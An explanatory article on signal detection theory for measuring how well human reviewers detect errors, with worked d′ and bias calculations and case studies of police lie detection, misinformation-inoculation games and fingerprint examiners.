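# Signal detection theory for measuring how well human reviewers detect errors

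## Sensitivity and response bias: the model and a worked example

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how people decide between two possibilities when the evidence is uncertain. Psychologists, radiologists and engineers use it to study tasks in which people sort items into two kinds, such as X-rays with and without a tumour or documents with and without a mistake. Its main use is to separate sensitivity, which is how well a person tells the two kinds of item apart, from response bias, which is how readily the person gives one answer rather than the other. Ordinary scores mix the two together. This matters when reviewing work for errors, because a reviewer can catch many errors either by distinguishing them well from correct work or by flagging nearly everything.

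The theory began with radar, where an operator watching a noisy screen has to decide whether a blip is an aircraft. In the 1950s, the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan worked out a general way to analyze such decisions (Acoustics Today, 2021, in a profile of the psychologist David Green). Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, asked how an observer should decide whether a varying voltage is noise alone or a signal plus noise. Tanner and Swets (1954), in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, applied the approach to people looking for a light against a lit background. This brought it into psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. Green and Swets then wrote the standard book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966). Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces part of the idea to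 Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that the felt heaviness of a weight varies from one lift to the next because the nervous system is noisy. On this view, a person who judges the lighter of two weights to be heavier isn't guessing, because it did feel heavier on that lift.

### The four outcomes of a review

A reviewer takes one item at a time and either flags it as containing an error or accepts it. The item is either faulty, with at least one error in it, or clean. That gives four possible outcomes:

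| | Reviewer flags the item | Reviewer accepts the item |
|---|---|---|
| **Faulty item** | Hit | Miss |
| **Clean item** | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

(Textbooks call a correct acceptance a "correct rejection", because the observer rejects the idea that a signal is present.)

The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty items that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of clean items that the reviewer flags. These two rates contain all the information in the table, because the other two rates follow from them. For example, a reviewer who flags 80% of the faulty items must have missed the other 20%. Medical writers call the hit rate "sensitivity", but in signal detection theory sensitivity means the ability to tell faulty items from clean ones, which cannot be calculated from the hit rate alone.

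Suppose two reviewers check the same 200 items, 100 faulty and 100 clean. Reviewer A flags 80 faulty items and 40 clean ones. Reviewer B flags 60 faulty items and 20 clean ones. A catches 20 more errors than B but also raises 20 more false alarms. A may be better at telling faulty items from clean ones, or may just be more willing to flag items.

### Two overlapping curves and a criterion

Suppose that each item seems wrong to the reviewer to some degree. Textbooks call this degree the evidence or the decision variable, and only the reviewer has access to it. It is high for a report with an obvious arithmetic error and low for a tidy, correct one. But it varies among items with errors and among items without them. Some errors barely register because the prose around them is fluent, while some correct items look odd because the writer used an unusual method. The same item can also seem more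 or less wrong to the same reviewer on different occasions, because of neural noise or lapses of attention (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*).

A plot of how often each amount of wrongness occurs would show one curve for clean items and another, further to the right, for faulty items. In the standard version of the theory, both are normal distributions (bell curves) with the same standard deviation, a measure of spread. The curves overlap, meaning some clean items feel worse than some faulty ones, which is why reviewers make mistakes.

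In the model, the reviewer turns a graded feeling of wrongness into a yes or no by applying a criterion. They flag items that feel more wrong than the criterion and accept the rest. The hit rate is the share of the area under the faulty curve that lies above the criterion, and the false-alarm rate is the corresponding share for the clean curve.

There is no rule for where the criterion should be. Wixted notes that the person making the judgement sets it, though instructions, incentives and pressure to answer quickly can all influence it. Lowering the criterion raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and raising it reduces both. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that the only way to raise the hit rate while lowering the false-alarm rate is to reduce the overlap between the curves. A reviewer may reduce the overlap by learning what a certain kind of error looks like, but a manager's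 instruction to be more careful may only lead the reviewer to lower the criterion.

Felt wrongness has no natural unit, so the model uses the standard deviation of the curves as its unit and the mean of the clean curve as zero. Reviewer A flags 40% of clean items. On a normal curve, 40% of the area lies above the point 0.253 standard deviations above the mean, so A's criterion is at 0.253. A also flags 80% of faulty items. On a normal curve, 80% of the area lies above the point 0.842 standard deviations below the mean, so the mean of A's faulty curve is 0.842 above the criterion, at 0.253 + 0.842 = 1.095.

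Reviewer B flags only 20% of clean items, which puts B's criterion at 0.842. B flags 60% of faulty items, which puts the mean of the faulty curve 0.253 above the criterion, at 0.842 + 0.253 = 1.095. The two reviewers therefore have identical curves. They are equally able to tell faulty items from clean ones, and their scores differ only because they use different criteria.

### The formulas for d′ and c

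The working above turned proportions into distances, and the function z does this in one step. z(p) is the point on a normal curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with a proportion p of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the mean, so z(50%) is 0. z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The spreadsheet function NORM.S.INV calculates z.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the means of the two curves:

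d′ = z(H) − z(F)

- Reviewer A: 0.842 − (−0.253) = 1.095
- Reviewer B: 0.253 − (−0.842) = 1.095

A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell faulty items from clean ones, and the measure has no upper limit. A value of about 1.10 indicates modest ability. A reviewer with that d′ and no bias toward either response would catch about 71% of faulty items and wrongly flag about 29% of clean ones. Negative values occur occasionally, and Stanislaw and Todorov attribute them to sampling error or to people confusing the two responses.

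Response bias, written c, is the distance of the criterion from the neutral point, which lies midway between the two means, where the curves cross:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

- Reviewer A: −½(0.842 − 0.253) = −0.29
- Reviewer B: −½(0.253 − 0.842) = +0.29

A negative c means that the reviewer is quick to flag, often called "liberal" in the literature, and a positive c means that the reviewer is slow to flag, or "conservative". Studies define c differently, so their values can't be safely compared without checking the definitions. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors drop the minus sign, which reverses every conclusion about bias. Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* measures c from the mean of the clean curve instead of from the neutral point, which would give A and B scores of 0.25 and 0.84, both positive. Many older studies report a different measure of bias, β, which is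 the height of the faulty curve at the criterion divided by the height of the clean curve there. One reason to prefer c is that β changes when d′ changes, even if the criterion stays the same distance from neutral.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

Because A and B have the same d′, either could match the other's results by moving their criterion. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots hit rate against false-alarm rate for every possible criterion, and A and B are two points on the same curve. A reviewer with this d′ who was cautious enough to flag only 5% of clean items would catch about 29% of the faulty ones, and one who was willing to flag 60% of clean items would catch about 91%. A reviewer with a higher d′ would be on a different curve, closer to the top left corner of the graph, where the hit rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is zero.

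The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, summarizes the curve in one number, which runs from 0.5 for a reviewer who cannot tell faulty items from clean ones to 1 for a perfect reviewer. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty item looks worse to the reviewer than a randomly chosen clean one. Landy proves this by slicing the area into thin horizontal strips and adding them up.

When the two curves are normal and equally wide, the AUC follows directly from d′. The difference in felt wrongness between the faulty item and the clean item is itself normally distributed. Its mean is d′, and its standard deviation is √2, because the variances of two independent quantities add. The AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

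AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

Φ is the inverse of z and converts a distance back into a proportion. For reviewers A and B, 1.095 divided by 1.414 is 0.774, and Φ(0.774) is 0.78. Either reviewer should pick out the faulty item 78 times in 100 when shown a faulty item beside a clean one.

An experimenter can run that comparison as a task, which psychologists call two-alternative forced choice. Wixted recommends it to researchers who only want to measure performance, since someone choosing between two items needs no criterion. Landy cautions that people often favour one of the two positions, for instance the item they saw second. The task also differs from ordinary reviewing, where items arrive one at a time with no guarantee that any of them is wrong.

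### Why a hit rate alone cannot rank reviewers

Anyone who ranked A and B by errors caught would put A first, by 80% to 60%. But a hit rate of 80% is compatible with almost any level of ability, depending on what happens with the clean items:

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 80% | 40% | 1.10 |
| 80% | 20% | 1.68 |
| 80% | 5% | 2.49 |

The reviewer in the top row flags four items in five regardless of their contents. Wixted gives the extreme case, a memory test in which a person studies 25 faces and then sees the same 25 again. Someone who says "yes, I saw that one" every time scores 100%, whether their memory is excellent or nonexistent. Mixing in new faces fixes this, but Wixted remarks that researchers still leave them out surprisingly often. The equivalent mistake in a study of reviewers is to give them only documents with errors and count how many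 of the errors they find.

Confusing sensitivity with response bias has led people to misjudge why detection is poor. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory quality-control inspectors, who tend to detect fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Usually this happens because they become less willing to flag items, a change in response bias that is easily mistaken for a loss of sensitivity from fatigue. Remedies for this change in bias would fail if sensitivity had dropped. In radiology, L. H. Garland reported to the Radiological Society of North America in 1949 that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. His colleagues found this disturbing until it emerged that part of the disagreement came from differing criteria.

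Percent correct, unlike the hit rate, counts clean items as well as faulty ones, but it also depends on how common errors are. On the 200 items, half of which were faulty, A makes 80 + 60 = 140 correct decisions and B makes 60 + 80 = 140, so both score 70%. In most workplaces, that would be an unusually high proportion of faulty items. If one item in ten is faulty, then out of 1,000 items A catches 80 of the 100 errors and accepts 540 of the 900 clean items, which makes 620 correct decisions. B catches 60 errors and accepts 720 clean items, which makes 780. B now leads by 78% to 62%, although neither reviewer's hit rate or false-alarm rate has changed.

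| Share of items that are faulty | A: decisions correct | B: decisions correct | Accepting everything unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 78% | 90% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| 90% | 78% | 62% | 10% |

The last column shows the more serious problem with percent correct. When errors are rare, someone who passes every document without reading it scores higher than both reviewers. The best criterion for a reviewer depends on how common faulty items are and how harmful misses and false alarms are, but percent correct treats a missed error and a needless query as equally bad.

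Percent correct can also mislead when faulty and clean items are equally common. A and B tie at 50% because their criteria happen to be equally far from neutral, on opposite sides. Wixted compares two people who take a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. One has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, and scores 84% correct. The other has a hit rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, and scores 74%. Both have a d′ of about 2.0, but the second person scores ten points lower because they say "old" far more freely (c = −1).

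### Scores that correct for guessing

Researchers have long tried to correct the hit rate with simpler arithmetic than z-scores, but their methods rank A and B differently. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate gives 0.40 for both. Dividing the hit rate by the false-alarm rate gives 2 for A and 3 for B, so B looks better. Using (H − F)/(1 − F) gives 0.67 for A and 0.50 for B, so A looks better.

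Wixted explains that every such score assumes a theory of what goes on in the person's head, whether or not the researcher realizes it. The formula (H − F)/(1 − F), for example, assumes that a reviewer either detects the error or has no information at all, and flags a fixed share of items at random in the second case. If reviewers work this way, A detects the error in 67% of faulty items and B in only 50%, so the signal detection conclusion that they are equally sensitive is wrong.

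We can tell the two theories apart by asking A to be more cautious. Suppose A cuts the false-alarm rate from 40% to 20%. Under the guessing theory, A gives up only some random flags, and the hit rate falls from 80% to 73%. Under signal detection theory, A also misses faulty items that felt only mildly wrong, and the hit rate falls to 60%, the same as B's. Guessing theories of this kind predict ROC curves made of straight lines, while signal detection theory predicts a smooth, bowed curve. Psychologists have argued over the shape for decades. One point in favour of signal detection theory is that people can report degrees of confidence, which is hard to explain if evidence is either present or absent.

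The equal-variance model assumes that the clean and faulty curves have the same width. If the faulty curve is wider, d′ will change when the criterion moves, even though the reviewer's ability has not. Stanislaw and Todorov consider this assumption particularly suspect. A single hit rate and false-alarm rate cannot test it, so the reviewer has to give confidence ratings. The tie between A and B is exact only if the assumption holds, and researchers who find two groups with the same d′ but very different criteria should treat the tie with some caution.

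### Hit rates of 100% and false-alarm rates of 0%

The formulas give no usable value for d′ or c when a reviewer flags every faulty item or no clean ones, because z(100%) is infinite and z(0%) is minus infinity. This happens often in small studies. If a reviewer C sees 20 faulty and 20 clean items, and flags 16 of the faulty ones and none of the clean ones, C is obviously good. But the false-alarm rate is zero because the test was short, and C would presumably flag some clean items in a much longer one.

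One widely used remedy is the log-linear correction. The researcher adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 0.5 to the number of false alarms, then adds 1 to the number of faulty items and 1 to the number of clean items, and only then works out the rates. For C:

- Hit rate: 16.5/21 = 78.6%, with a z of 0.79
- False-alarm rate: 0.5/21 = 2.4%, with a z of −1.98
- d′ = 2.77 and c = +0.59

The main alternative replaces only rates of 0 and 1, changing 0 to 1/(2N) and 1 to 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items used to calculate the rate. In 1999 Stanislaw and Todorov called this the most common remedy, and Wixted uses it too. For C it gives a very similar d′ of 2.80.

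Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values of d'*, compared the two rules by simulation. He simulated observers with true d′ values from 0 to 3, five different criteria and between 20 and 400 trials, and ran each combination 10,000 times. The log-linear rule usually gave estimates closer to the true d′, and its errors were always underestimates. The 1/(2N) rule could err in either direction, which makes a difference between two groups harder to interpret. Both rules did badly when observers had extreme criteria. In one case, with a true d′ of 1, a false-alarm rate of 95% and 100 trials, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average estimate of 0.56.

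Advocates of the log-linear rule recommend applying it to every reviewer in a study, including those with ordinary rates, so that everyone's data get the same treatment. The correction lowers d′ more when there are fewer items. Reviewer A's d′ falls from 1.10 to 1.08 with 100 faulty and 100 clean items, and to 1.03 with 20 of each and the same hit and false-alarm rates. A study in which experts checked many items and novices only a few would therefore show a small gap between the groups even if they were equally able.

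Wixted regards frequent extreme rates as a sign of a problem with the experiment. The task may be too easy, the instructions may push people to one end of the scale, or there may be too few items. He would rather researchers fix the procedure than switch to a score that can handle zeros.

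## Police officers and students judging truth and lies

Detectives judge whether people are lying as part of their job, and many have taken courses in how to do it. Psychologists have compared them with college students several times, and the detectives' experience seems to change their response bias (c) far more reliably than it improves their sensitivity (d′).

Judging truth and lies matters most before an interrogation, when American detectives usually hold a neutral interview to decide whether the suspect is worth interrogating. The psychologist Saul Kassin, in *On the Psychology of Confessions*, recalls asking many investigators whether their persuasive methods might make innocent people confess. The most common answer was "No, because I do not interrogate innocent people." The interview is a kind of review in which the detective looks for guilt. Judging a guilty suspect guilty is a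 hit, and judging an innocent suspect guilty is a false alarm.

### Suspects who deny the crime

Many investigators learn the Reid technique, a method of interviewing and interrogation whose manual lists signs of deception such as averted gaze, slouching and rehearsed answers. Its promoters claim that trained investigators can tell truth from lies 85% of the time. Kassin and Christina Fong tested the training in 1999. They filmed guilty and innocent people denying one of four staged crimes. They then showed the tapes to students, some of whom they had randomly chosen to learn the technique. Overall, the students did no better than chance. The trained students were less accurate than the untrained ones, more confident, and more likely to say "guilty".

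Because students who take a short course are not detectives, Meissner and Kassin (2002) tested police investigators in *He's Guilty!*. They first pooled six earlier studies, four that compared investigators with untrained people and two that trained some participants and left others untrained. They then showed the 1999 tapes to 44 police investigators, 25 from Florida and 19 from Ontario, and compared them with 20 trained and 20 untrained students. Each person watched eight male suspects deny a crime, four of them guilty, and decided who was lying. The experimenters told the investigators that between a quarter and three quarters of the suspects were lying.

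In both the pooled studies and the new one, Meissner and Kassin found that training and experience made people more likely to answer "deceit", but found no effect on how well they told liars from truth-tellers. The investigators were also more confident than the students. Among the police, longer service and special training were both associated with a stronger bias toward answering "deceit", but not with greater accuracy. In a later review, Kassin described the investigators more harshly, as less accurate than the students and no better than chance.

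Police officers are not randomly assigned to their careers, so their bias could come from the kind of person who joins. But the 1999 experiment randomly assigned students to the training course, and those who took it showed the same bias towards judging suspects guilty, so training probably contributes. The evidence on sensitivity is weaker. Each judge saw only four guilty and four innocent suspects, so changing one answer moves a judge's hit rate or false-alarm rate by 25 percentage points, and a small police advantage could go unnoticed.

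### Prisoners confessing to real and invented crimes

An officer may judge a suspect's denial to be a lie because he distrusts what people say or because he presumes that suspects are guilty. His judgments of confessions can distinguish these explanations, because an officer who distrusts what people say would reject a confession and one who presumes guilt would accept it.

Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005), in *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, paid male inmates of a Massachusetts prison $20 each to record two statements. In one, the inmate described the crime he was imprisoned for. In the other, he made up a confession to the previous inmate's crime after hearing a sentence or two about it. An interviewer followed every statement with the same ten questions about who, when, where and how. The experimenters then made a 45-minute tape of ten different men. Five confessed truthfully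 to crimes that ranged from car theft to armed robbery, and the other five falsely confessed to the same crimes.

The judges were 61 psychology students and 57 investigators from Florida and Texas, who had nearly 11 years of experience on average. About half of each group watched the tape and the rest only listened to it. The experimenters told the judges that some of the statements were true and some false, but not how many. After each statement, the judges circled "guilty" or "innocent" and rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

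Students were right 58.8% of the time and investigators 48.3%, while chance would give 50%. The investigators were more confident than the students (7.35 versus 6.21). Across all the judges, higher confidence went with slightly lower accuracy. The table also includes a second experiment, in which the judges knew that half the confessions were true.

| | Guilty men judged guilty (hit rate) | Innocent men judged guilty (false-alarm rate) | Correct | Confidence | d′ | c |
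|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, proportion unknown | 62.9% | 46.1% | 58.8% | 6.21 | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| Investigators, proportion unknown | 63.8% | 67.1% | 48.3% | 7.35 | −0.09 | −0.40 |
| Students, told half are true | 53.3% | 45.7% | 53.8% | 5.74 | 0.19 | +0.01 |
| Investigators, told half are true | 50.0% | 53.0% | 48.5% | 7.03 | −0.08 | −0.04 |

(The values of d′ and c come from putting each group's average rates into the formulas. Kassin and colleagues used two related indices, A′ and B″D, which rank the groups in the same way in the first experiment.)

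Both groups identified the guilty men equally often, but the investigators believed two-thirds of the false confessions and the students fewer than half. The investigators' bias is therefore a presumption of guilt rather than a general suspicion of what people say, which would have made them doubt the confessions.

This time the investigators also had lower sensitivity than the students, a difference Meissner and Kassin had not reported for denials. Investigators with more years of service had lower sensitivity and a stronger bias towards guilt. Those with special training also had a stronger bias, but their sensitivity was not reliably lower.

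A d′ just below zero is hard to distinguish from no ability at all, but investigators who watched the videotape did worse. They were right only 42.1% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about −0.43 given their rates. Investigators who only heard the tape scored 54.5%. Students also did better with audio alone, at 64.1% against 53.4% on video. Kassin and colleagues suspect that police training is partly responsible, since it teaches officers to watch for cues such as averted gaze that don't distinguish liars from truth-tellers. This is plausible, but the tape had only ten men on it, so a single inmate who looked honest while lying would lower the score of everyone who watched him.

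### Telling the judges how many confessions are true

The investigators may have been using a criterion that suits police work but not the laboratory. False confessions are probably much rarer in a police station than the 50% on the tape, so officers may reasonably learn to accept most confessions.

For the second experiment, Kassin and colleagues showed the videotape to 20 more investigators and 21 more students and told them that exactly half of the confessions were true. The instruction moved the criterion as intended. The investigators accepted 51.5% of the confessions, compared with 65.4% in the first experiment, and their bias no longer differed reliably from the students'. But the investigators were right 48.5% of the time and the students 53.8%, and neither group did reliably better than chance. The investigators were still much more confident than the students.

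Correcting the bias could do little for people with no sensitivity, because a judge whose d′ is zero will on average get half the answers right on a tape split evenly between true and false confessions, wherever the criterion is. A better criterion would have raised the investigators' score if they could tell the confessions apart but had set their criterion in the wrong place. With 41 people, the experiment could still have missed a modest ability to tell them apart.

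### Counting only the guilty suspects caught

If the experimenters had put only the five guilty men on the tape, they could not have measured the 21-point gap in false alarms between the two groups. Going by the rates in the first experiment, the investigators would have recognized 63.8% of the guilty men and the students 62.9%. From those figures, a reader would conclude that the two groups were equally good, and might trust the investigators more because they were surer of themselves.

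The same count would lead to the wrong conclusion about whether the instruction about proportions helped. Investigators who watched the video recognized 57.9% of the guilty men without the instruction and 50.0% with it, so the instruction seems to have made them worse. But they also judged 73.6% of the innocent men guilty without it and 53.0% with it, which is a much larger improvement.

When suspects deny guilt, a bias towards judging people guilty can look like skill at detecting lies. In the first confession experiment, the investigators judged 65.4% of all the men guilty and the students judged 54.6% guilty. If both groups judged denials at those rates and had no ability to tell lies from truth, the investigators would catch about 65% of the lies and the students about 55%. A researcher who reported only the lies caught would find a ten-point advantage for experience, but the investigators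 would also accuse about 65% of the innocent suspects, ten points more than the students.

In the confession experiment the liars were the innocent men, so the same lean towards "guilty" reduced the number of lies the investigators caught. They caught only 32.9%, while the students caught 53.9%. This lean therefore makes officers look good at detecting lies when the liars are guilty and bad at it when the liars are innocent.

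### Whether low stakes hide real expertise

The strongest objection to these experiments is that the liars had little to lose. The inmates got their $20 for taking part, and the people in the staged crimes faced no prison sentence. A real suspect may be frightened and struggle to keep a story straight. An experienced detective might notice signs of this that a student would miss.

ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) give the objection a theoretical basis. They propose that people register lies accurately without being aware of it, and that the information reaches conscious judgement when missing a lie would cost more than showing distrust. High-stakes or threatening situations should therefore help. On this account, an officer filling in a questionnaire about a stranger on tape has little reason to draw on whatever skill he has.

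Kassin and colleagues accept that low stakes and a few minutes' preparation can weaken the signs of lying. They add that prisoners may be unusually practised liars, and that some may have worked true episodes into their false stories. They reply that the students judged the same tapes, so the difficulty of the task cannot explain why the officers did worse. This argument holds, but officers might still have a skill that appears only when the liar is afraid.

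The direct evidence on high-stakes lies is mixed. In one study that Kassin and colleagues describe, Vrij and Mann (2001) showed police officers press conferences in which people pleaded for help in finding relatives they had killed. The officers did no better than chance. Officers did better in Mann, Vrij and Bull (2004), where they distinguished truths from lies in recordings of police interviews. But they judged one statement at a time and did not decide whether a suspect was guilty. The study also did not test laypeople on the same recordings or vary the stakes.

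A high score for officers is not evidence of expertise without laypeople's scores for comparison. Vrij (2008) concludes in *Detecting Lies and Deceit* that serious lies are often somewhat easier to detect than white lies, but that professionals typically separate truth from lies no better than laypeople. High stakes may raise d′ for officers and laypeople alike. To show that low-stakes experiments hide expertise, researchers would need to have officers and laypeople judge the same high-stakes recordings and find that the officers' lead is larger than in low-stakes experiments.

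Another complaint is that these officers could only watch, while detectives normally ask questions. Kassin cites an experiment by Hartwig and colleagues (2004) in which some officers interviewed students suspected of a staged crime and others watched the recordings. Overall accuracy was no better than chance, and the interviewers did no better than the watchers. False confessions in real cases may be even harder to judge than the ones on the prison tape. After hours of interrogation, an innocent suspect may have rehearsed the story many times and learned details of the crime from the police.

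Some people do seem to be good at telling truth from lies. Kassin mentions a project that had tested more than 13,000 people and found 15 who could consistently judge at least 80% of cases correctly. Such a small fraction gives no reason to expect the skill in a typical detective. Experience can produce sensitivity in other work, as it does for fingerprint examiners, but detectives have less to learn from if Vrij is right that no behaviour, form of words or bodily response occurs only in people who are lying.

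### Games that teach people to spot false news

The pattern seen in police officers also appears in training for the public. Bad News and Go Viral! are online games meant to help people recognize misinformation. They are based on inoculation theory, the idea that exposure to a weakened form of a manipulative technique helps people resist it later.

To test the games, researchers typically asked people to rate how reliable or manipulative true and fake news items were, before and after playing. Most studies also had a control group that played an unrelated game. Players came to trust the fake items less, and the researchers concluded that the games worked. Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation* that critics faulted the researchers for counting how much more often people identified false stories as misinformation without allowing for any change in how often they mislabelled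 true ones.

In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalyzed the existing data using ROC analysis, which is possible because each point on the rating scale can serve as a separate criterion. If a player becomes equally distrustful of everything, the ratings of fake news fall, which looks like learning, but the area under the ROC curve stays the same.

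Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that the games did not improve discrimination but made players more likely to call news false, whether or not it was. They concluded that the games were less effective than people had thought and might even be counterproductive. This could happen if most of the news a person sees is true, because a little extra distrust of all of it may then cause more mistakes than it prevents.

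Four research teams later repeated one of the Bad News experiments with more true tweets. All four confirmed the original finding that players believed false tweets less. Players also believed true tweets less, by the same or nearly the same amount.

Supporters of inoculation have since studied discernment directly. Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2024), in *Gamified inoculation reduces susceptibility to misinformation from political ingroups*, treated the ability to tell misinformation from real news as a separate research question from susceptibility to misinformation. McDonald, Rayburn Reeves and colleagues (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Improves Manipulativeness Discernment for Political Misinformation*, reported a more favourable result for a different tool. They taught people three manipulation techniques, using either a game or a written guide, and both groups showed better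 discernment than a control group. This evidence is weaker than the reanalysis because it comes from a short conference abstract with no hit or false-alarm rates. Both findings could be right, because recognizing a particular technique is a different task from deciding whether a story is true.

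## Fingerprint examiners and novices comparing prints

Unlike the detectives in the previous section, fingerprint examiners are much better than students at the task they do for a living. They are also more cautious about saying "match".

When police lift a fingerprint from a crime scene (a "latent" print), an examiner compares it with a clear print from a suspect, or from a candidate found by a database search, and decides whether the same finger left both. In signal detection terms, a pair from the same finger corresponds to a faulty item, a pair from different fingers to a clean one, and answering "match" to flagging. A miss may let a guilty person go, and a false alarm may put an innocent person in court.

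### Thirty-seven examiners and thirty-seven students

Examiners testified for about a century, and many called their method infallible, before psychologists ran controlled tests of their accuracy. Tangen, Thompson and McCarthy (2011), in *Identifying Fingerprint Expertise*, recruited 37 qualified examiners from five Australian police organizations and 37 undergraduates. Each person judged 36 pairs of prints, 12 of each of these kinds:

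- **Matches:** a simulated crime-scene print beside a clear print of the same finger.
- **Similar non-matches:** a simulated crime-scene print beside the closest wrong print that a search of Australia's national database could supply.
- **Unrelated non-matches:** a simulated crime-scene print beside a wrong print picked at random.

A research assistant dusted the simulated prints from known fingers, so the researchers knew the right answers. They also varied the pairings between participants, so that a print in a matching pair for one person was in a non-matching pair for another. Participants rated each pair from 1 (sure different) to 12 (sure same), with no "inconclusive" option, and the researchers counted ratings of 7 or more as "match".

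| Share of pairs called a match | Matches (hit rate) | Similar non-matches (false-alarm rate) | Unrelated non-matches (false-alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners | 92.1% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Students | 74.5% | 55.2% | 23.0% |

The false-alarm rate for similar non-matches gives these values:

- Examiners: d′ = 1.41 − (−2.47) = 3.88, and c = −½(1.41 − 2.47) = +0.53
- Students: d′ = 0.66 − 0.13 = 0.53, and c = −½(0.66 + 0.13) = −0.40

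Shown a match beside a similar non-match, a student would pick out the match about 65 times in 100, and an examiner would do so almost every time. The examiners were also reluctant to say "match", while the students said it readily. Two-thirds of the pairs were non-matches, which would justify a little caution, but the examiners still made 35 misses and only 3 false alarms on similar non-matches.

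The figure of 3.88 is uncertain because it depends on only three false alarms in 444 judgements. With one false alarm, the examiners' d′ would have been 4.25, and with six it would have been 3.62. These values come from each group's pooled answers because 12 pairs of each kind are too few to score a very good examiner individually. An examiner who made no mistakes on the matches and similar non-matches would get a d′ of only 3.54 after the log-linear correction. The conclusion that the examiners were far more sensitive than the students still holds.

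*Fingerprinting Error Rates Down Under* (2012), a post on a blog about forensic science and the law, raises the better objection that the students were working for course credit and may not have thought hard about 36 comparisons. But they were using the evidence, because they said "match" to 75% of the matches, 55% of the similar non-matches and 23% of the unrelated pairs. People who clicked without looking would have said it equally often to every kind of pair. More effort might have narrowed the gap between the students and the examiners, but it seems unlikely to have closed it.

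The examiners' 0.68% is also not the error rate of fingerprinting in general, because the examiners knew they were taking a test and the experimenters chose how difficult the pairs would be. Thompson, Tangen and McCarthy (2013) say in *Evidence for Expertise in Fingerprint Identification* that presenting it as the general rate would be disingenuous.

### Easy and difficult non-matches

If the researchers had used only unrelated non-matches, the students' false-alarm rate would have been 23%, giving them a d′ of 1.40 and a c of +0.04. They would have looked moderately able and almost free of bias. With the similar non-matches, the same students look poor at the task and biased toward "match".

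The students probably used the same criterion for both kinds of non-match, since they judged them in the same test. The curve for similar non-matches lies closer to the curve for matches. If the match curve has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, the students' criterion is at −0.66. They rejected most of the unrelated non-matches, whose mean is well below the criterion at −1.40, but accepted more than half of the similar ones, whose mean is just above it at −0.53. The value of c changes because the neutral point, midway between the match and non-match means, moves when one of the curves does. Two studies can therefore report different biases for people who require the same amount of resemblance before they say "match".

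The examiners' lead in percent correct depends heavily on the choice of non-matches too. The table assumes a test with equal numbers of matches and non-matches:

| Non-matches in the test | Examiners correct | Students correct | Examiners' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated only | 96% | 76% | 20 points |
| Similar only | 96% | 60% | 36 points |

The examiners' score hardly changes between the two kinds of non-match, because they rejected nearly every pair of either kind. Unrelated pairs are too easy to measure the examiners' ability. The examiners made no false alarms on these pairs, so their d′ needs the log-linear correction. The corrected value is 4.46, but it depends largely on the number of trials in the test.

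Easy items can also hide differences among experts, because a test on which almost everyone scores perfectly cannot show whether twenty years of experience is better than five. In *Fact or friction* (Stevenage and Pitfield, 2016), British examiners often scored at or near the maximum on a matching task, however long they had been in the job.

Difficult non-matches also more closely resemble the mistakes that matter in police work. A database search picks out the prints, from among millions, that look most like the latent, so the wrong candidates tend to be look-alikes. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, such a search ranked the American lawyer Brandon Mayfield's print fourth among the candidates. An FBI analyst declared a match, and three other examiners confirmed it. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before Spanish police matched the print to another man.

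Another way to make a test harder is to degrade the images. Thompson and Tangen (2014), in *The Nature of Expertise in Fingerprint Matching*, added visual noise to pairs of prints until fingerprint experts judged that too little detail was left for an identification. They then tested 13 examiners and 30 students. The examiners gave the right answer 87.2% of the time, compared with 71.9% for the students. The examiners did as well on similar non-matches as on matches, while the students did much worse on similar non-matches. In a separate experiment, the examiners did no better than students at recognizing prints they had studied a few minutes earlier, and both groups were near chance. The examiners' expertise therefore seems to lie in comparing prints, especially similar ones, rather than in remembering them.

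### Genuine crime-scene prints and trainees

The simulated prints may have been cleaner than those examiners handle at work. *Human Matching Performance of Genuine Crime Scene Latent Fingerprints* (Thompson, Tangen and McCarthy, 2014) repeated the experiment with prints from real cases. It tested 37 examiners, 37 novices and two small groups of trainees. Each person judged 45 pairs, again a mixture of matches, similar non-matches and unrelated non-matches.

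The examiners were again far more accurate than the novices, mainly because they correctly rejected similar non-matches. They were even more reluctant to say "match" than they had been with simulated prints, and this caution lowered their overall accuracy. Their criterion may have suited the courtroom better than the test, since a false alarm in court could lead to an innocent person's conviction.

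| Group | People | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners | 37 | 17.5 years on average | Far more accurate than novices, and cautious |
| Intermediate trainees | 8 | 3.5 years on average | About as accurate as examiners |
| New trainees | 9 | A five-week full-time course, or six months' experience | No better than novices at telling matches from similar non-matches, but more cautious |
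| Novices | 37 | None | Poor at rejecting similar non-matches |

Like people who took lie-detection training, the new trainees differed from untrained people in response bias but not in sensitivity. Lie-detection training had made people more willing to call a statement a lie, whereas the new trainees had become less willing to call two prints a match. Only people with several years of practice had higher sensitivity than untrained people.

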